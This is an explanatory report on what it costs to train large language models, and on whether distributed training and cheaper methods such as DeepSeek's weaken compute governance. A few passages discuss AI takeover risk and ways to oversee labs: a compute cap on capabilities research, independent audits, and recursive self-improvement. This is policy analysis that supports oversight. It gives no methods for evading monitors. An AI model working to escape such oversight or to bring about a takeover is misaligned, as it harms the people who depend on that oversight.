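# The compute cost of training large language models: who can afford it, what distributed training changes, and what follows for safety

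## What training compute is and why it matters for safety

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, renting the chips for a single training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. Many plans for making AI safe rely on this, because a government that wants to know who is building a dangerous system needs to watch only a few developers and a modest number of very large data centres. Researchers have meanwhile found ways to train one model on distant machines connected by slow links. How far this undermines the plans depends on what the new methods save. Whether training needs less compute in total, whether it needs less in one place, and whether a developer can afford it are separate questions that people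 often confuse.

### From text to operations

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first pre-train the model by running a huge body of text through it in batches. For each batch, they measure how far the model's predictions were from the tokens that actually followed, then adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. In post-training, developers train it further for conversation and particular tasks, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, its attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

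The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit of chip speed. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

A simple rule links the size of a model to its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting. When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Calculating the changes means working backwards through the model at about twice that cost, so another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

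**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

The count leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the same text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their models mostly read 1,024 tokens at a time, but the omission matters more for very long texts. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N counts only these active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give an answer about thirty times too high.

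Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download, is a good example because Meta published so much about it. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama Team (2024) reported the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Like most published estimates, it covers pre-training. The Institute for Law & AI article notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that people usually count only the final pre-training run, without the test runs before it or the post-training after it.

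### From operations to dollars

Turning operations into money takes three more numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

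Meta trained the model on H100 chips, which NVIDIA rates at a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The Llama Team reached a utilisation of 38 to 43% of that peak. At 40%, one chip performs about 1.42×10^18 useful operations an hour, so the whole run takes about 27 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $53 million.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers all three model sizes, reports 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest, about 16% more than the formula gives. Interruptions probably account for most of the difference. The Llama Team reported that useful training time was just over 90% of elapsed time, and a loss of one tenth would raise the estimate to 29.6 million hours. The estimate is close enough to Meta's figure to trust the formula for models whose developers publish less.

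The price is less certain. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year rental contracts for an H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, which would raise the estimate from $45 million to $63 million for the same work. Utilisation matters as much. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35% for pre-training on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. At 25%, the Llama run would cost $85 million.

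These figures estimate the cost of the final training run on rented hardware. Meta used its own clusters, and the formula leaves out salaries, data and the experiments that come before a final run, which usually cost more than the run itself. Llama 3.1-405B is also an old example. It ranked second of 67 models on a combined index of benchmarks at its release and now ranks 169th of 248, according to the *Llama 3.1-405B* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps databases on AI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would cost roughly $700 million on the assumptions used for Llama. The true cost may well be higher, since reinforcement learning tends to run at lower utilisation than pre-training.

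### What the operations buy

Developers pay these sums because more compute has reliably produced better models. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as compute grows, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided model size and data grow along with it. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. This gain is small, but the trend held over many orders of magnitude, so developers can plan around it. The Llama Team, for example, trained small models with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, extrapolated by a factor of several thousand to their full budget, and got a recommended size of 402 billion parameters. They built a model with 405 billion, and their forecast of its score on a test of science questions was only slightly too low.

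Abilities that matter for safety, though, follow prediction error less neatly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when performance rose well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, but the Institute for Law & AI article argues that in many uses only the right answer counts. Either way, compute is a decent guide to a model's general capability but a poor guide to whether it can do a particular dangerous thing. The article therefore treats a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, as a filter for selecting models for closer inspection.

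The relationship between compute and ability also changes over time. The article cites estimates that better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as a doubling of the compute budget, so a fixed level of ability needs less and less compute. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep using more. A compute threshold meant to track those developers therefore has to rise over time, while one meant to keep a particular ability out of circulation has to fall.

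### Why the chips sit in one building

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B alone take up 810 gigabytes, and training needs much more memory than that. The Llama Team split the model across chips. Eight chips in one server shared the computation for each layer, and sixteen such groups each handled a different set of consecutive layers, so each copy of the model ran on 128 chips. For most of pre-training, they ran 128 copies, or replicas, in parallel on 16,384 chips, with each replica processing a different share of the text.

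After every step, the replicas exchange the changes they have calculated and combine them into one new set of weights, so that they all stay the same. Newer methods are designed to do this synchronisation less often. In the Llama Team's run, a step covered 16 million tokens. That is about 4×10^19 operations by the 6ND rule, which 16,384 chips finish in about six seconds at the reported speed. The team added up the changes in 32-bit numbers, four bytes each, so a full set for the model comes to 1.6 terabytes. Sending it once over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second would take three and a half hours, and the chips would be idle while they waited for it.

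Meta used a very fast network over a short distance. Chips within a server communicated over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, and those in different servers over links of 400 gigabits per second each. Racks of 16 chips formed pods of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in the same building made up the cluster. The links between pods had only a seventh of the full capacity, so the engineers arranged the work to send as little as possible across them. They kept the chips that divided up a layer inside one server, where communication is fastest, and let the traffic between replicas travel furthest, because delay affects it least. Most methods for training over long distances also place the long-distance links between replicas. Google's DiLoCo, for instance, lets each replica work alone for many steps before it synchronises with the others.

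Working in lockstep also makes training vulnerable to problems with individual chips. One failed chip can force the whole job to restart, and one slow chip can hold up thousands of others. Over 54 days the Llama Team counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. They needed significant manual work only three times, but they owned every machine and could inspect any of them. Anyone training on strangers' computers would have to handle failures without that access.

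### The case for governing compute

The physical bulk of this equipment attracts people who want to regulate AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for compute governance, which means steering AI development by regulating computing hardware and its use, or by using information about them. They argue that regulating only the use of finished models would come too late for the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it, so its users are hard to find, and thieves can steal even a model that its developer keeps private. Some harms can also spread beyond the place where the model runs. For example, a pathogen design can spread without the model that helped create it. Sastry and colleagues therefore focus on the development stage, and they think compute is the easiest input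 to govern, for four reasons.

Training compute is detectable because a large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and needs construction permits, cooling and a grid connection. Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and permit records. It estimates that the New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic and Amazon, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding one does not reveal what runs on it.

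Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Published algorithms are much harder to restrict, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to limit access to the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of research talent. Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips in 2024.

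Sastry and colleagues want to use these properties to see who is developing what, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules. They acknowledge that this could intrude on privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. Compute rules would also miss small specialised models that are dangerous in a narrow field. Their main safeguard is to regulate industrial-scale computing and exempt anything smaller. That seems right as long as dangerous training happens at industrial scale. If someone could assemble a large run out of many small pools of chips, the exemption would let them avoid the rules.

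Decentralised training would not weaken all four properties equally. Detectability depends most on training in one large place, and Sastry and colleagues concede that decentralised training could undermine it. Ten sites of ten megawatts are each far less conspicuous than one of a hundred, and no single site reveals the size of the run. Supply-chain concentration does not depend on location, since the chips come from the same factories wherever they are used. Quantifiability would be partly weakened. The 6ND rule gives the same answer for a scattered run as for a compact one, but somebody has to know the totals, and if a developer divides a run among several cloud companies, each sees only a part. Excludability depends on who owns the chips. A company that trains across five of its own data centres is as easy to cut off as a company with one, but cutting off a run on machines with five hundred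 owners would require each owner to refuse.

### Many sites or many owners

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) asked policymakers to use that last difference to distinguish distributed from decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across data centres that are far apart. In decentralised training, a community supplies the compute and no central body coordinates the run. Both use the same low-communication methods, which synchronise rarely or send compressed updates, often cutting traffic by a factor of about 500.

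Large companies and start-ups distribute training for different reasons. Large companies spread a run over several sites because they struggle to get enough electricity at one site. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI had already used several data centres for GPT-4.5, as had Google for Gemini 1.5. The start-ups behind decentralised training mostly want to reduce the dominance of such companies, and some aim for permissionless networks, which anyone may join without approval. No training network had yet operated entirely without central coordination when Kryś and colleagues wrote, so their second category, taken strictly, was empty. The term "decentralised training" is more useful in a looser sense, for runs on compute that many independent parties contribute, even if one company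 still organises the work.

Distributed training is thus mainly a way for the richest developers to keep growing, and a regulator would still be able to identify them. Decentralised training is harder to oversee, but its chips have to come from people who own far fewer of them. Five companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but doesn't reduce the amount they need.

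Sastry and colleagues name three conditions under which compute governance works best: a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A better algorithm may halve the number of operations but still need every chip in one data centre. Synchronising chips less often may remove the need for a single large data centre without changing the number of operations. Location is not in the cost formula and affects cost only indirectly, through utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. A network of volunteers may split the cost among a thousand people without reducing the total.

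So there are three questions to ask of any new training method, and of any budget, forecast or law that bears on one:

1. Does it reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability?
2. Does it reduce the need to have that compute in one place?
3. Does it reduce the money needed, or only change who pays?

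## OpenAI and Anthropic: what it costs to stay at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for very large training runs, the experiments that come before each run, and the chips used to serve customers after it. The experiments and chips cost far more than the run itself, so a method that made the run cheaper, or split its cost among many people, would remove only part of the barrier to competing with them.

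### What OpenAI's money bought in 2024

The most detailed public breakdown of a frontier developer's compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI owned few AI chips that year and used Microsoft's data centres, so its cloud bill covers nearly all its compute. From press reports, Epoch AI put the bill at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into a total of about $5 billion for research and development, compared with $1.8 billion for inference.

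Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the video model Sora Turbo. The total was about $500 million, or 10% of the research bill. Most of it probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about that model's hardware than about the number of operations its training required, so it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The estimate runs from $130 million with every input at its low end to $1.2 billion with every input at its high end, so the 10% is rough.

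The spending totals are also uncertain. They come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The guess of two years matters less. Assuming one year would raise the share of final runs to about 12%, and three would lower it to about 8%.

The rest of the $5 billion went on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. A developer at the frontier can't look up which changes to a model will still help at full size, so it has to test many of them on smaller models first. Someone with $500 million in 2024 could have rented the same chips for the same number of hours, but would not have known what to run on them. (The split is in dollars. As Denain and Wu point out, experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the actual operations is probably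 smaller.)

Staff are another large cost. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of that cost, hardware 47 to 67%, and energy only 2 to 6%.

The cost of the final training run can fall while the cost of competing rises. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, but probably more in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

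All this may overstate what a rival needs, because a follower can skip much of the exploration by reading the leaders' papers, training on text that their models produce, or learning that something is possible. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. They had data on only two followers, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and only MiniMax clearly fitted the prediction. It seems safe to say that a follower could make the same discoveries for less than the $5 billion it cost to make them first, though how much less is unknown.

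### Anthropic's bill in 2026

Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, before items such as interest and depreciation. That implies total costs of $9.7 billion for the year before those items, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in that one quarter of 2026.

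The documents Anthropic filed in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public give more detail. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so compute was equivalent to more than half of expenses. The company attributed the loss to buying $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Roughly half of the quarter's compute spending was therefore at the higher rate. A company that could plan further ahead, or borrow more cheaply, would get more chips for the same money.

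The $10 billion total does not separate training from serving customers, so it cannot be read as a training budget. OpenAI's 2024 split, roughly three quarters for research and one quarter for serving, may not apply to a company with Anthropic's revenue. Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, discusses a shift at the leading developers from inference towards research. Patel founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and follows these companies closely, but the direction of the shift is not enough to work out Anthropic's split.

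Anthropic has also committed to spending far more than it does now. The filing lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as running over the next two decades. About $121 billion of that is for Google's cloud. The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, spending $895.4 billion would take 22 years. OpenAI has made commitments of similar size, which Parekh's *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (2026) put at $750 billion in September.

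Anthropic doesn't have this money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The share sale would add between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, based on the number of new shares and the price range in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). The rest has to come from future revenue and from lenders who expect that revenue to arrive.

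Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors, and the chips serve as collateral. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the chips' deployment, covers most of the loss that the collateral doesn't cover on $30 billion of the debt. The largest tranche with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%, partly because those investors are also repaid last. Google gives similar support for the rent on five data centres, whose builders have borrowed another $15.2 billion.

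Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That looks right for Anthropic, which is a fair test because lenders put up much of the money before its revenue rose sharply. Broadcom and Google accept the risk because they gain from each deployment and expect Anthropic to have enough paying customers to keep the chips busy. A newcomer such as a university or a network of volunteers would have no comparable income to pledge.

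### The price of a gigawatt and of a run

The borrowed money buys mostly hardware. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. Writing off the whole $38 billion over five years would bring the yearly cost, including operation, to $8.5 billion, though five years is too short for the buildings, which last longer than the chips. Patel puts the base cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, evidently per year, which comes to $10 billion to $15 billion for a gigawatt.

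A single run needs only part of such a site for part of a year. The table below applies the cost formula to a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run, at different utilisations and chip-hour prices, using the H100's peak speed throughout. The first and last rows use the ends of the ranges that Denain and Wu give for pre-training. The fourth row is for a run in which half the operations are reinforcement learning, for which 10% utilisation is plausible.

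| Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | 400 million | $0.6 billion |
| 40%, as for Llama 3.1-405B | $2.00 | 350 million | $0.7 billion |
| 25% | $2.00 | 560 million | $1.1 billion |
| Half at 40%, half at 10% | $2.00 | 880 million | $1.8 billion |
| 15% | $3.00 | 940 million | $2.8 billion |

Published estimates for the most expensive runs are lower than the formula's. The record in Epoch AI's database, charted in Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, stood in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. Much of the gap comes from different accounting. The database counts energy and the wear on the developer's own hardware, whereas the formula uses rental prices, and Cottier and colleagues found that renting is about twice as expensive on average. Halving the third row gives about $560 million, which is roughly consistent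 with the database. Both methods suggest that a run of this size costs around a billion dollars to rent and perhaps half that for an owner.

A single training run is small relative to the companies' budgets and the capacity of the newest data centres. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a run costing $1 billion would take 2% of that. The New Carlisle site, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, could finish a run of 5×10^26 operations in three weeks at 40% utilisation.

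Cottier and colleagues forecast in June 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They had estimated the cost of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, and found that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Poleg's chart shows the record cost rising roughly tenfold since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That is about a doubling every year, the bottom of the interval, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have meant about an eighteenfold rise.

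The forecast may still come true on time. If the record run cost $500 million in mid-2026 for a company that owns its hardware, and costs keep doubling every year, they will reach $1 billion in mid-2027. At rental prices, some run has quite possibly passed $1 billion already. This check is rough because the database covers only some models and the record can change as Epoch AI adds estimates. Cottier and colleagues also expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations, and it has. Their forecast was about single runs, so it could not show that the companies' total compute spending would grow even faster, by a factor of three to four a year.

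Developers also have little room left to make runs larger by training for longer, which adds compute without adding chips. Since 2020, they have lengthened frontier runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms, and that the trend will reach this limit around 2027. Further growth would then require more chips at once, either at one site or spread over several with methods such as Google's DiLoCo.

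### Who can pay now

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute out of revenue, investment and debt. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August at an annual rate of more than $40 billion and cites a report of $65 billion for Anthropic. The other developers with comparable compute belong to larger companies that can subsidise them. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most compute at the end of 2025, though Google's figure is very uncertain. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, Meta's laboratory was probably not the leader, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, was probably fifth.

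The cloud owners can pay too, whether they train models themselves or rent out the chips. In April, Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that the largest of them would make nearly $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. But even they are nearing the limit of what their existing businesses can fund. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

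States are the remaining candidates. Any large, rich country could afford a gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, although no government is among the five developers with the most compute. A state that wanted to join them would have to compete for the same chips and engineers, which would probably be harder than finding the money.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In principle, the owners of the rest could combine enough of it for a very large run. But Patel predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will have most of the world's usable compute by 2028, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. He says that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 goes to the two companies. Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt, several times the base cost. Patel's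 prediction depends on such margins lasting, and they are already under some pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### Whether concentration makes AI safer

The main argument that having few frontier developers helps safety is that five companies are far easier for a regulator to inspect than five hundred, and can more easily agree among themselves. An exchange in late 2026 shows how such an agreement might work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in his company's pre-training loss, the error in predicting the next token. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,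 replied for Anthropic by publishing that company's loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance, pre-training loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would miss any abilities a model gains from that training.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the research itself. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use all their compute, an independent auditor would verify the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. OpenAI's 2024 figures are a good reason to take this approach seriously, because a rule limited to final training runs would have covered only about a tenth of the company's spending on research compute.

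The proposal also fits the companies' finances better than a simple halt would. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments must keep paying for its chips however it uses them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%, so the chips still earn money. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to negotiate something more durable.

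Pacing capabilities research would require someone to define it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignoring activities that use little compute. Ignoring those activities keeps auditing manageable, but is safe only while progress depends on large amounts of compute.

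But concentration also gives power to the few who remain. Cottier and colleagues warned in 2024 that rising costs could concentrate influence over frontier AI and limit innovation. Anthropic's filing shows how narrow control can be even inside one company. A single share, held through a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and choose a majority of the board, is meant to check this control. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and says the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

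Having few competitors doesn't stop frontier companies from racing. AP (2026) reported in November 2026 that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, amid calls for a slowdown. Better tools would also speed up development, so this doesn't prove a race. Anthropic's filing is stronger evidence about motives. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). The company also told investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

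Anthropic's chief executive would reply that none of this makes disaster inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The possibility of requiring them matters most here. If each company will slow down only when the others do, willingness is not enough, and somebody must be able to compel them all. Concentration makes that easier because there are few companies to bind.

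Secrecy is harder to answer, because even a few well-known companies can reveal little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside these labs. Anthropic has begun to publish some internal measurements and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. An early measurement put safety work at about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is more than most companies disclose, but it covers only one week and Anthropic measured it itself. Larsen and Dean's independent auditor would be a real improvement. Westover and Sheffield also value outside access to the models, because it spreads both power and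 information about what the models can do.

Concentration looks useful for safety only if someone outside the companies has the authority to inspect them and make them stop. Concentration makes such oversight easier but doesn't create it. Without oversight, a few executives under heavy commercial pressure make the decisions.

Few developers can afford to train frontier models, but other models soon gain the same abilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Overseeing the few frontier developers therefore gives a government early warning of a dangerous ability, and perhaps a year to prepare before it is widely available.

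## DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai: cheaper training in a single data centre

Several Chinese companies have trained models close to the frontier with a small fraction of OpenAI's money. One reason is that developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. It is separate from any saving from spreading a training run over distant sites. DeepSeek, the most famous example, trained its model in a single cluster.

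### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million and gives enough detail to recompute it. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3×10^24 FLOP under the 6ND rule. Pre-training took 2.664 million H800 chip-hours, training on longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours costs $5.576 million.

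The chip-hours are believable. They imply that each chip performed about 3.4×10^14 useful operations per second, or 35% of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster, and utilisation was 23% of the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers an independent check. It predicts 2.9×10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, using general formulas for how much training a model of V3's size should need. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a price of little more than $1 per chip-hour.

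Training Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took about eleven and a half times as many operations and chip-hours as training V3. The chips in the two runs therefore worked at almost the same speed, and DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours almost entirely because V3 needed fewer operations. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outscored every other open model, including Llama 3.1-405B, on three broad knowledge exams.

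Much of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. In most of V3's layers, a router scores many small sub-networks, called experts, for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. The model can store what it learns in 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers used to prevent this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on a small adjustment to each expert's score that affects only the routing. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

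The design also means that each copy of the model needs a fast local network. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to their experts and back at each of these layers, many times within a single step. DeepSeek wrote software that carries out most of this communication while the chips are calculating, so they rarely have to wait. V3 therefore needed less compute, but the chips still had to be in one place. DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta used for most of Llama's pre-training, for less than two months.

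DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data that led to V3. The figure covers only chip rental, so it also excludes salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours of post-training almost certainly do not include the cost of building that model. OpenAI's yearly budget covers much more than one training run, so a fairer comparison is with the roughly $390 million that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5's final run. DeepSeek's run cost about one-seventieth of that.

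### What DeepSeek disclosed in 2026

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the successor to V3, in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, and V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pre-training took 9.7×10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro and 2.5×10^24 for V4-Flash. Unlike for V3, DeepSeek's account of the pre-training doesn't include chip-hours or a price. If the chips worked as fast as they did for V3 and cost $2 an hour, pre-training would have cost about $16 million for V4-Pro and about $4 million for V4-Flash. Both estimates are probably a little low, because the 6ND rule leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, and DeepSeek trained partly on texts of up to a million tokens.

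V4-Flash is good evidence that the compute needed for a given ability is still falling. Its pre-training took about a quarter fewer operations than V3's, yet before post-training it beat V3.2, a late-2025 model with as many parameters as V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. V4-Flash scored higher on nearly all the knowledge tests but lower on some of the mathematics and programming tests, including one coding benchmark where it scored 57% against V3.2's 64%. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods, but it changed all of these at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

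A count of pre-training operations also leaves out more of the cost than it used to. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. For V4, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with its own reinforcement learning. It then merged their skills into one model by having that model write its own answers and training it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist.

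In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, again without disclosing its training cost. The model uses 8 billion active parameters to read its input and 16 billion to write its output. DeepSeek said it outperformed V4-Pro, which it began to phase out. This doesn't prove that V4.1-Flash took less compute to train, because DeepSeek attributes its results partly to more reinforcement learning. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in ability.

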